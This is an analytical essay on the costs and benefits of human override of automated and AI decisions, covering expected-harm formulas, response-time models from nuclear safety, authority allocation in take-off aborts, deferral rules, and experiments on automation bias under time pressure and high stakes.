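The detector whose errors have the lower expected harm should do the job. Suppose one reading in a thousand at a plant signals a real failure. An operator misses 30% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal readings, while an automatic detector misses 5% and raises a false alarm on 2%. The automatic detector is better if a missed failure does more than about 40 times as much harm as a false alarm. Greater severity therefore favours the automatic detector here, because it misses fewer failures.

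The same reasoning applies to override if the "failure" is an error in a system's output. Without a reviewer, every error goes through and nobody overrides a correct output, so the expected cost is *p* × *L*. A reviewer with detection rate *d* and false override rate *f* changes it to

*p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*

where *K* is now the cost of a false override. Override pays if the second figure is lower than the first, which simplifies to

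*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*

The left side is the harm reviewers prevent, and the right side is the harm they cause. The table applies the condition to 10,000 cases from a system that errs 1% of the time, using invented figures for a careful reviewer and a hurried one.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False override rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Override pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
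| Careful | 60% | 5% | 60 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | *L* > 8.25 × *K* |
| Hurried | 30% | 15% | 30 of 100 | 1,485 of 9,900 | *L* > 49.5 × *K* |

Even the careful reviewer is wrong in about eight out of nine overrides, because correct outputs outnumber errors by 99 to one. But if the system approves payments and a false override only delays a payment by a day, *L* could easily be a thousand times *K*, and even the hurried reviewer would still be useful.

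The result changes when both mistakes are grave. Suppose software decides which patients need emergency surgery, and a needless operation is as dangerous as a missed one. *L* then equals *K*, and override makes the outcome worse with either reviewer. The software alone would make 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases. The careful reviewer would raise the total to 535 (40 uncaught errors and 495 false overrides), and the hurried one would raise it to 1,555. Making both mistakes ten times as harmful would not change which option is better, because it would multiply both sides of the condition by ten. When the two mistakes are equally harmful, the careful reviewer helps only if the software errs in more than about 7.7% of cases, and the hurried reviewer only if it errs in more than a third.

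A rule that requires override because the stakes are high therefore accounts for *L* but not *K*. Severity is a reason for human override when overriding leads to a much less harmful outcome than the error would, such as a delayed payment or a stopped factory robot.

The condition treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but reviewers can trade one for the other by being more or less ready to intervene. If a reviewer thinks an output is wrong with probability *q*, the best policy is to override when

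*q* > *K* ÷ (*K* + *L*)

With *L* at 20 times *K*, that means overriding any output more than about 4.8% likely to be wrong. A reviewer who estimated *q* accurately and followed this policy would never make matters worse on average, because they would leave the output alone whenever the evidence against it was too weak. The damage in the surgery example comes from reviewers who misjudge the odds of an error or how much harm each kind of mistake does. Someone who believes the software is wrong one time in ten, when it is wrong one time in a hundred, will suspect errors too often. Telling reviewers the system's measured error rate is an easy way to reduce this problem, although it may also encourage them to stop checking.

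Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. One possible criterion is a cap on how often the worst outcome may occur, such as the limit of one fatal fire in 100,000 years used at some chemical plants. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors cut the frequency of uncaught errors by a factor of 2.5, and a regulator might want that reduction even if it came with many false overrides. Reviewers would need to catch 90% to match the tenfold reduction that process engineers typically credit to an operator.

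### How a deadline changes the calculation

None of this accounts for reviewers who run out of time. Nuclear engineers estimate that risk in human reliability analysis, the study of how often people fail at safety tasks. In IDHEAS-ECA, a method from 2022, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, divides the chance of failure into two parts. *Pc* is the chance that the crew gets the task wrong, for example by misunderstanding an alarm, and *Pt* is the chance that the required time exceeds the available time. The overall chance of failure is

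1 − (1 − *Pc*) × (1 − *Pt*)

To find *Pt*, analysts need to know how completion times vary across crews. Most crews finish close to the median, but a few take much longer. The NRC recommends modeling required time with a lognormal distribution, which has this shape. It relies on a comparison of four distributions against recorded completion times, in which the lognormal fitted best.

A lognormal distribution has two parameters, the median and a spread, sigma. If sigma is 0.8 and the median response takes 10 seconds, 19% of people respond within 5 seconds, 50% within 10 and 92% within 30. To give 99% of people enough time, a designer would have to allow about 64 seconds, more than six times the median. These figures are also illustrative.

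Let *r* be the chance that the reviewer responds in time. Under supervised operation, where a late response changes nothing, the net benefit of override per case is

*r* × [*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*]

With five seconds available, the careful reviewer catches about 12 errors in 10,000 cases instead of 60. False overrides fall in the same proportion, from 495 to about 96, so *L* must still exceed 8.25 times *K*. Missed deadlines therefore reduce the benefit of override without changing the threshold, but the smaller benefit may no longer cover the reviewer's wages. The threshold does change when haste makes people less accurate, as the difference between the careful and the hurried reviewer shows.

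In practice the two effects probably overlap. The formula assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to be late for obvious and subtle errors, but subtle errors take longer to spot. Many of the cases that most needed a person would then get late responses, and the detection rate among timely responses would be a poor guide to how reviewers do on the late ones.

Requiring prior approval makes inaction the default instead. If the chance to act expires after five seconds, 81% of correct actions are lost because nobody approves them in time. Whether that is better than letting errors through again depends on *L*, *K* and how rare errors are.

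In an NRC example, crews have to set up a portable generator. Half finish within 30 minutes and 95% within 40. A lognormal curve through those two points gives a *Pt* of about 1% if the crew has 45 minutes and about 19% if it has 35. The extra ten minutes reduce the risk of failure far more than a small improvement in the crew's accuracy would.

The available time is uncertain too. If its median stays at 45 minutes but there is a 1 in 20 chance that the crew has less than about 32 minutes, *Pt* rises from 1% to about 6%. This is why the NRC warns that using a single value for available time understates the risk. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability from the Convolution*, similarly criticize single values for required time, which can hide the variation between crews.

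Response-time curves have a mixed record when tested against real crews. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) compares times recorded in a full-scale nuclear simulator with the predictions of the older human cognitive reliability (HCR) model. The times agreed with the model's basic framework, but the results were very sensitive to which type of behaviour the analyst thought the task involved. The comparison also raised doubts about the model's methods for estimating the median response time. An analyst can therefore choose a curve with the right general shape and still predict times that are too short or too long.

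The newer method doesn't remove this problem. The NRC acknowledges that timing data may not exist for an action, in which case analysts estimate a range and assume what share of crews falls within it. It also had contractors gather experts' advice on estimating the two times. Nuclear plants at least have procedures, regular crews and simulators. Someone supervising a new AI agent may have none of these, so an estimate of their response time would be closer to a guess.

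### Inagaki's take-off problem

If a person probably can't respond in time, the machine could have the last word for as long as the emergency lasts. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, analysed such a case in *Adaptive Automation* (2003), an engine failure while an aircraft is accelerating down the runway. The pilot must either abort the take-off or continue, climb and make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to abort below a speed called V1 and continue from V1 onwards, because by then there may not be enough runway left to stop.

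The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and start to slow the aircraft. An airliner moving at 140 knots covers about 144 metres in two seconds. The alert may also be false, or a burst tyre or bird strike may produce symptoms similar to those of engine failure. A pilot who can't tell whether the engine has failed may hesitate, and a correct decision to abort can come too late.

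Inagaki built a probability model with these features and compared the expected loss, given an alert, under different allocations of authority. The result was that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide:

- Far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Almost at V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has failed.
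- In between, the better choice depends on the situation.

A stripped-down version shows why the answer changes with speed. Suppose the computer aborts after every alert below V1, including the share *m* that are false, and that each needless abort costs *K*. Suppose also that the pilot recognises every false alert but has a chance *h* of aborting too late, which costs *C*. The computer does better if

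*h* × *C* > *m* × *K*

If one alert in five is false and running off the runway is 20 times as harmful as a needless abort, the computer should decide once the chance of a late abort, *h*, exceeds 1%. At low speed there is plenty of runway left, so *h* is close to zero and the pilot's ability to dismiss false alerts matters more. Near V1, a moment's hesitation can cause an accident. The harm from a needless abort, *K*, also rises with speed because hard braking from high speed is dangerous, so there is no universal speed at which authority should pass from the pilot to the computer.

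Designers could let the pilot keep the last word by making the decision easier. A conventional display shows "Engine failure", which the pilot has to interpret under pressure because it means abort before V1 and continue after it. Inagaki's analysis found that the pilot could have authority at all times only if the display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead. In a later experiment with Takae and Moray, however, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority shifted between the person and the machine. This result is more useful than the model's alone because it tests the obvious alternative to taking the decision away from the pilot.

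Some combat aircraft already shift authority in this way, leaving the pilot in control for as long as the pilot can still prevent a crash. When a collision with the ground is imminent, the computer warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does so aggressively, the computer doesn't intervene, but if the pilot fails to respond, it takes control and pulls up itself.

A simulation of a nuclear emergency suggests that the best level of automation also depends on what designers want to minimise. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki modelled the steps for dealing with a leaking steam generator tube at three levels of automation. Giving the operator a limited time to veto each action was fastest on average. Letting the computer act and then inform the operator created the least mental load. Waiting for the operator's approval was best on neither measure. The simulation relied on assumed reliabilities for people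 and machines, so it can't show that approval is unnecessary in a real plant.

### Objections about responsibility and error

Many engineers hold that a person must always have final authority over automation, but Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* that this depends on the context, because human abilities are limited. They use probability theory to argue for letting a car take over authority from its driver in some situations. They also note the connection between authority and responsibility, which is the source of the strongest opposition.

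In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett says that "the human cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome." Like Bainbridge, she objects to designs that leave a person to take over at short notice when the automation fails.

Her criticism could support either side. If pilots remain responsible for the flight, it seems unfair to let a computer make the decision that determines whether everyone survives. But pilots aren't responsible in any useful sense for a decision they can't reliably make in two seconds. Sterz and colleagues argue that responsibility requires causal power and knowledge, and a pilot who can't tell a failed engine from a burst tyre lacks the knowledge. It would be more defensible to hold the manufacturer and the regulator accountable for what the computer does near V1, and the pilot accountable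 for the rest of the flight. A law or contract would have to establish this division, because a probability model can't.

The other main objection is that the model may be wrong. Inagaki points out that a computer can fail because of its hardware, its software or bad data, so pilots may have to monitor it on top of their other work. A faulty sensor that triggers a false alert could also make the computer abort, whereas a pilot might notice that the aircraft is still accelerating normally. The threshold also depends on estimates of how often pilots hesitate and how bad each outcome would be. In the simplified version, increasing the share of false alerts from one in five to one in two raises the critical chance of a late abort from 1% to 2.5%.

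Shifting authority between a person and a computer can itself cause errors. If pilots don't know exactly when the computer will take over, its behaviour may surprise them, and they may resist a correct action or wait for one that never comes. Inagaki notes that car designers can't even assume that drivers have had much training.

Following the engineer William Rouse, Inagaki gives a practical reason not to leave the handover entirely to people. They need help most when they are overloaded, which is when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it. Laboratory experiments that Inagaki cites give some support to both sides. In one, participants managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to switch on the automation. In others, computer-initiated help worked better when workload changed abruptly, and tired participants were less likely to switch on the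 automation when they should have.

These arguments support machine authority most strongly when a decision is brief, there are few options, and the deadline and consequences are well understood. The decision to reject a take-off fits that description unusually well. Most decisions about benefits, jobs or medical treatment don't, and they rarely have to be made within two seconds.

### Rules that send cases to people

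When there is more time to decide, software can instead decide some cases and pass the rest to a person, using a deferral rule to determine which. C. K. Chow analysed the basic version in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. Under this rule, the software accepts its most likely answer if the probability of that answer is high enough, and otherwise rejects the case and leaves it for someone else.

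The threshold follows from the costs. If the software's answer is wrong with probability *q*, an error costs *L*, and a referral costs *c* but always leads to the right answer, the software should refer the case when

*q* × *L* > *c*

In the simplest form of the proportionality principle, if a referral costs €5, the software should refer a €100 decision when it is more than 5% likely to be wrong, and a €10,000 decision when it is more than 0.05% likely to be wrong.

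Real reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer would get the case wrong with probability *e*, referral pays only when

(*q* − *e*) × *L* > *c*

For a reviewer who is wrong 3% of the time, the threshold for the €10,000 decision rises from 0.05% to 3.05%. If the software is less likely to be wrong than the reviewer, referral is not worthwhile, however large *L* is. A rule that sends every high-stakes case to a person rests on the often unstated assumption that the person is better at those cases.

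In "learning to defer", researchers train software to estimate this difference. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed an early version in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag developed a method with stronger theoretical guarantees in 2020. Suppose a program that reads scans is unsure about both blurred scans and scans showing a rare disease. Chow's rule would send all of them to a radiologist. A system that has learned from radiologists' past decisions might send only the rare disease cases, because radiologists can't read the blurred scans either.

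Later work adds limits on reviewers' time. If an organisation can review only 100 cases a day, it should choose the 100 with the largest values of (*q* − *e*) × *L*, rather than every case above a fixed threshold. In 2024 Alves and colleagues proposed a method for distributing fraud cases among analysts who differ in ability and each have a workload limit. They tested it with simulated analysts, who don't get tired or change how they work when all the easy cases are removed from their queue.

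All deferral rules depend on *q*, so a system that is confidently wrong will not refer the case. An organisation can estimate how often this happens by sending reviewers a random sample of the cases the system decided with high confidence. This takes some review time, but without it nobody will see the errors that the rule should have sent to a person.

### How much time each case gets

A deferral rule must also fit the number of reviewers. Six reviewers who each spend seven hours a day on cases have 2,520 minutes between them. If the system refers 500 cases a day, each case gets about five minutes, and if it refers 2,000, each gets about 76 seconds. The law and the software may be the same at either caseload, and an organisation could truthfully report both times that a person reviewed every case.

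Whether 76 seconds per case is enough depends on the task, but suppose that careful reviewers held to that limit perform like the hurried ones in the earlier table. Of 2,000 cases, 20 contain an error. The reviewers could instead spend five minutes on each of a quarter of the cases and let the rest through unreviewed. How well this works depends on how the organisation chooses that quarter.

| Arrangement | Errors among reviewed cases | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden |
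|---|---|---|---|
| 76 seconds on all 2,000 cases | 20 | 6 | 297 |
| Five minutes on 500 cases chosen at random | 5 | 3 | About 25 |
| Five minutes on 500 cases that contain half the errors | 10 | 6 | About 25 |

With a moderately good method of picking suspicious cases, the reviewers catch as many errors as before and wrongly override about a twelfth as many correct outputs. *L* has to be more than only about four times *K*, instead of 49.5 times. But 1,500 people receive a decision that nobody has checked. That may be unacceptable if they have a right to human consideration, and it would break Canada's rule for systems at Levels III and IV. An organisation under such a rule would need 24 reviewers to give all 2,000 cases five minutes each.

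These averages also assume that work arrives evenly. In the simplest queueing model, one reviewer handles cases that arrive at random and take five minutes each on average. The average wait is five minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time and 45 minutes if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. A team with 500 five-minute cases a day has almost no slack, so an urgent case could miss its deadline before anyone opens it. Reviewers of urgent cases need idle time, even though it can look wasteful in a budget.

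### What the models need to know

| Input | How to estimate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The system's error rate | Audit a random sample of outputs | Someone must know the right answers |
| Detection rate | Plant errors, or recheck cases that reviewers approved | Missed errors stay hidden in ordinary records |
| False override rate | Include known correct outputs in tests | Nobody sees what would have happened without the override |
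| Costs of an error and a false override | Follow up on affected people, or ask them | The costs may fall on different people |
| Required time | Time people in realistic exercises | The few slowest responses matter most |
| Available time | Calculate how the harm develops | It varies from case to case |
| The reviewer's error rate on referred cases | Compare decisions with later outcomes | Referred cases are harder than past cases |

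Controlled experiments have measured how often reviewers catch errors in some tasks, and records from some deployed systems show how many seconds reviewers spend on each case. Organisations rarely measure false overrides or the harm they cause. If a loan officer overrides a correct approval, the bank never makes the loan and so never learns that the applicant would have repaid it.

The override rate can't fill this gap. In the earlier example, the careful reviewer overrides 5.55% of outputs. A system that errs 5% of the time, with a reviewer who catches 90% of its errors and wrongly overrides about 1.1% of its correct outputs, produces the same override rate. In this second case, override reduces expected harm even if an error does only a quarter as much harm as a false override. In the first, an error must do more than eight times as much harm as a false override.

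The cost figures also depend on whose losses count. A bank that wrongly refuses a mortgage loses some interest, while one that wrongly grants a mortgage could face a large default. A wrongly refused applicant may lose a home. A bank that counted only its own losses could conclude that its staff should readily override approvals but rarely override refusals.

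## Experiments on people who review machine advice

A bank can calculate what a false override would cost, but it needs an experiment to measure how often its staff make one. In such experiments, researchers show people a series of cases with a machine's advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and record which advice the people reject. The tasks usually take seconds or minutes, so these experiments also offer direct evidence on whether reviewers still catch errors when time is short.

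### What a deadline does

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 online participants did a version of a passport officer's job. They saw 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each. After each pair disappeared, participants said whether the two photos showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer, with no time limit. The system was correct on 92.3% of the pairs, and participants were told so in the instructions.

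Participants were right 65.3% of the time on their own and 78.9% of the time with the system's answer. Their accuracy improved more after 2 seconds of viewing than after 10. But at every time limit, they would have done much better by accepting all of the system's answers.

When the system was wrong, its answer made people less accurate. Compared with participants' first answers, accuracy on those pairs fell by 44% after 2 seconds of viewing, 45% after 5 and 31% after 10. The time limits did not differ significantly in the statistical tests, but each participant saw only two wrong answers at each limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

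By a rough estimate from the published counts, participants rejected about 27% of the system's wrong answers and 17% of its right ones in their final answers. Right answers were twelve times as common, so almost nine in ten overrides were mistakes. Letting these participants override the system would reduce total harm only if an uncaught error did more than about 7.5 times as much harm as a false override. That could well be true at a border, where a false override may only mean a second check, while an uncaught error may let in someone with a stolen passport.

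Participants changed their minds mostly when they were unsure. Those who had guessed switched to the system's answer on about 30% of pairs, compared with 7% for those who felt certain. Taking advice when in doubt is sensible if the system is usually right, but Hua and colleagues placed the system's errors on the pairs that a real system found hardest. If people also find those pairs hard, they will tend to accept the system's answer where it most needs checking.

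In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The estimate matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. The participants judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

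On average, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements, however, an expert moved an estimate across the 25% threshold for one common test to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of the AI-assisted judgements. Half of those 38 errors occurred under the countdown, and these were larger, averaging 28 percentage points from the true value instead of 19, but Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference for significance.

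The even split does not rule out an effect of the countdown. Even if every judgement were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points, so a rise from 7% to 11% could have gone unnoticed. The 7% is also calculated over judgements that include ones where the AI was right, which makes the experts look more resistant to wrong advice than they were. But it may overstate the AI's influence, because some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks anyway, and no group repeated the task without the AI. The experts did give the AI's estimate slightly more weight under the countdown, and that difference was statistically significant.

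Time pressure had a clearer effect in a puzzle study. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues asked online participants to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying logical rules. A programmed adviser recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an adequate but second-best one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. Some of the 316 participants in the second experiment saw two on-screen timers, one counting down the 20-minute session and one suggesting a maximum of 60 seconds per puzzle, while others had no timers.

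When the advice appeared together with the puzzle, people with timers agreed with 59% of the wrong or second-best recommendations, compared with 41% for people without timers. The timers cut the average time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41 and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 77% to 74%, with half credit for a second-best answer. A manager who looked only at speed and accuracy would miss that reviewers were accepting more of the adviser's errors.

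An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 participants, found no significant increase. Each person alternated between blocks with and without timers, and people kept hurrying after the timers were gone. If this happens at work, giving hurried reviewers more time may not be enough to slow them down.

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) tested people who had little reason to defer to a machine. In an airport security task, 45 novices searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives, with either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. For half of the bags, they had a programmed aid that was right 85% of the time. The 5-second limit reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, with no sign that people depended more on the aid. Having the aid slightly reduced accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.3%.

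Participants with less time searched a smaller part of the image before declaring a bag clear, and they missed more weapons. If they didn't answer in time, the bag counted as clear, so running out of time had the same result as approving the bag, as it does under supervised operation.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 emergency clinicians to watch 12 simulated cases of injured children and decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Every case had a time limit. In some cases, a simulated AI system summarised the patient's information and gave a recommendation, which was right three times out of four. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with this support as without any.

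The recommendation appeared only after the clinician had heard the whole case, and in a third of the decisions the clinician had already answered and moved on by then. When clinicians saw a wrong recommendation, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 2 of 71 decisions. They were almost as unlikely to correct a wrong answer after seeing a correct recommendation, and left 51 such answers unchanged. Since so few answers changed, the recommendations can explain only part of the improvement.

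| Experiment | Reviewers | Time pressure | Source of the advice | Effect of pressure on following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 129 laypeople | Faces visible for 2, 5 or 10 seconds | Simulated system, 92.3% accurate | No significant rise |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Ten-second countdown or none | Real image detector of a 2019 design | Same frequency, apparently larger errors |
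| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | 316 laypeople | Session countdown and a suggested 60 seconds per puzzle, or neither | Programmed adviser, best answer 60% of the time | Rise from 41% to 59% when advice came first |
| Rieger and colleagues | 45 novices | 5 or 10 seconds | Programmed aid, 85% accurate | No sign of greater dependence |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | 35 clinicians | A limit in every case | Simulated system, right in 75% of decisions | Not tested |

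### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement may come from whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own decision. Mastrianni and colleagues compare two earlier experiments with opposite results. In Rastogi and colleagues (2022), participants saw an AI prediction at the start and were better at moving away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In Cao and colleagues (2023), participants decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation, and more time made them more willing to accept it. In both experiments, people short of time tended to stay with what came first, which was the AI's prediction in the 2022 study and their own decision in the 2023 study.

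The same explanation fits the alien puzzles, where the timers raised agreement with bad advice more when the advice came first. It also fits the emergency clinicians, who had usually made up their minds before the AI gave its advice. The face-matching results fit less well, because participants answered first and still switched more often when they had seen the faces only briefly. But in that experiment the time pressure applied only to the first look, so participants formed weak opinions and then had unlimited time to abandon them.

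The aid's accuracy relative to the person's also matters. At 2 seconds per pair, the face-matching participants were far less accurate than a system that was right 92% of the time, so it was rational for them to rely on it more. The luggage screeners, by contrast, could match or beat their aid. A deadline makes deference more attractive when the person's accuracy drops well below the machine's, which can happen even in a job where the person normally outperforms the machine.

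Researchers also disagree about what counts as reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is critical. Hua and colleagues describe work by the same two researchers in which people with an aid searched medical images less thoroughly under time pressure, but they take this as a sign of greater reliance. A reviewer can look at less of the evidence and still reject the machine's answer. That reviewer is independent of the machine but poorly informed, which is another reason not to judge oversight by override rates.

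How researchers impose time pressure may also matter. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in clinics usually comes from a high caseload rather than a countdown. Of the five experiments in the table, only the one with alien puzzles came close to this, because participants had to treat as many patients as they could in one session and the timed group could see how much of it was left. That group also had a timer for each puzzle, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Reviewers with a queue can save time on easy cases and spend it on hard ones, which might help, but they can also rush through every case to finish the day's work. Hua and colleagues mention earlier research in which a limit on the whole session did more damage than a limit on each case.

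### Do people review more carefully when more is at stake?

Rules that require human control over the most serious decisions would be easier to defend if people judged better when more was at stake. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested whether they do by asking 52 online participants to diagnose an invented bone disease from mock X-rays of computer-generated creatures. Participants worked first alone and then with suggestions from an image classifier based on a 2018 design, which was right on 28 of the 40 images.

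One group read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a bonus of £1.50. The other read that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, but only if they were much more accurate. The second group took longer over each diagnosis with the AI, but they were no more accurate overall and were wrong more often when the AI was wrong. When the AI wrongly disagreed with a correct first answer, the median participant kept that answer 33% of the time in the high-stakes group and 42% of the time in the low-stakes group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

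Someone who accepted every AI suggestion would also have earned none of the larger bonus, because they would have been right only 70% of the time. Johnson suggests that people unsure of their own judgement may have wanted to share responsibility with the AI.

This result warrants caution, partly because both groups gave the task the highest importance rating on average, so the disease's description and the bonus may not have changed how much people cared. At low stakes, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer, with odds about three times as high for each standard deviation of extra time. At raised stakes, this advantage fell to almost exactly zero but did not reverse. These estimates support a milder claim than Johnson's conclusion that, at raised stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought.

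Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that money made people more resistant to bad advice. In five online experiments with 3,132 participants in total, people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that Step 3.5 Flash, a 2026 language model, almost always got wrong, or used wrong answers they had generated in advance.

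In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing if they declined to answer. In one, the payments reduced how often people asked for advice, from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six questions, and raised accuracy from 11% to 16%. In another, where the advice appeared automatically, the payments raised accuracy from 7% to 14%.

This recovery was limited. In one experiment, paid participants with access to the AI got 16% of answers right, compared with 27% for paid participants without it. Those without access also declined 41% of the questions, while those with access declined 8%. For someone reviewing a machine's output, declining to answer would mean passing the case to a colleague or asking for more information. Access to the AI made people much less likely to decline, even when each wrong answer cost them money.

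Differences in design help reconcile the two studies. Marcoccia and colleagues penalised each error and let participants opt out without penalty, while Johnson's participants had to choose a diagnosis and could lose a bonus at the end. Almost all of the film advice was also wrong, so any increase in suspicion improved the results. The payments may have made people more suspicious of the AI in general without helping them recognise which answers were wrong. If the advice had usually been right, the same suspicion would have led people to override correct advice more often.

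*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) simulated much graver decisions, with participants playing the operator of an armed drone. They briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Nobody was in danger, and participants could not check who was right because the images had disappeared.

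That last point also applies to real reviewers. If a reviewer has only a fading memory or a one-line summary to go on, higher stakes make them more eager to be right but give them no basis for a better decision. Severity is therefore a reason to give reviewers better evidence and enough time to use it, which a rule that only adds a person to the process does not do.

### Professionals and the average reviewer

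Professional experience helps, but how much varies with the task. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, some of them with wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did so about 82% and 46% of the time, so they still got more than half of the images with wrong suggestions wrong. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology staff with more years of experience also gave the AI less weight.

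The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on hiring and lending, with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. In its 2025 report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the centre concluded that the professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as a fair one. Their oversight didn't prevent discrimination when the system was discriminatory.

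This failure is probably harder to fix than a radiologist's. A mammogram contains evidence that a suggestion is wrong, and a more careful reader can find it, but discrimination often appears only across many decisions. If a system ranks a qualified woman slightly below an equally qualified man, a recruiter who sees only that comparison may reasonably accept it. Someone would have to compare hundreds of outcomes by sex to find the pattern, which is a job for an auditor rather than the person who approves each decision. The result directly concerns two uses listed in the EU AI Act, recruitment and credit scoring, where the Act relies partly on human oversight to protect fundamental rights.

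The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Combinations tended to lose accuracy in decision tasks and to do better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. They also tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, but to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

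The face-matching experiment is a typical case of the second kind, because people did better with the system than without it, but worse than the system alone. The luggage experiment doesn't fit the average, because people there were slightly better than the aid and still lost accuracy when they used it. A hospital or a bank cannot predict how its own reviewers will do from an average over 106 experiments, but the average is evidence against assuming that a person and a machine will correct each other's mistakes.

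These experiments don't justify removing the human reviewer. Most of them count every mistake equally, so their average result is weak evidence about tasks in which the machine's errors do much more harm than wrongly overriding it.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

If people tend to stay with what they see first, one remedy is to have them judge a case before they see the advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared this order with the reverse. In the first of its two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged whether each defendant was guilty. A fictitious AI system gave the right assessment in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third.

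One group gave their own judgement before they saw the AI's assessment. The other first had to confirm or change the AI's assessment, which Agudo and colleagues describe as the usual procedure in the public sector. When the AI's assessment was wrong, accuracy fell, particularly among people who saw it before they judged. The experiment is a fair test of the effect of order, but each participant saw only one wrong assessment, and the witness statements pointed clearly to one verdict, whereas real case files are often more mixed.

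In the alien puzzles with timers, people who answered before seeing the advice agreed with 44% of the bad recommendations, compared with 59% for people who saw it immediately, but they took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. At those speeds, a reviewer with seven hours for casework would finish about 460 cases a day instead of about 610, so an organisation would need a third more staff for the same caseload.

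Judging before seeing the advice does not fully protect people from wrong advice either. All participants in the face-matching experiment gave their own answer first, and wrong advice still made them less accurate. Mastrianni and colleagues add that judging first can make people less willing to accept advice, right or wrong. In an emergency, the advice may also arrive after the decision.

It may therefore be better to delay the advice only for some reviewers. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues divided participants by how often they had agreed with bad advice. Those who agreed more often scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice immediately and 70% when they answered first, while the others gained little from the delay. People's tendency to defer stayed fairly stable between the two halves of the session, so an organisation could plant errors in the advice to find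 out which reviewers would benefit.

The EU AI Act requires a second reviewer for some biometric matches, but two people working together may catch no more errors than one. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals in a simulated flight task. The crews were as likely as the individuals to miss events that the automation had failed to report, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions. One reason may be that each person expects the other to check. The experiment does not rule out a benefit from a second reviewer who works separately and sees neither the first reviewer's answer nor the machine's.

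In the same experiment, participants trained about automation bias and the errors it causes were less likely to follow wrong instructions, but just as likely to miss what the automation had left out. This makes sense, because only an instruction gives the person something specific to check. Such training might help a doctor question a false finding on a scan, but do less to help the doctor spot a tumour the software never marked.

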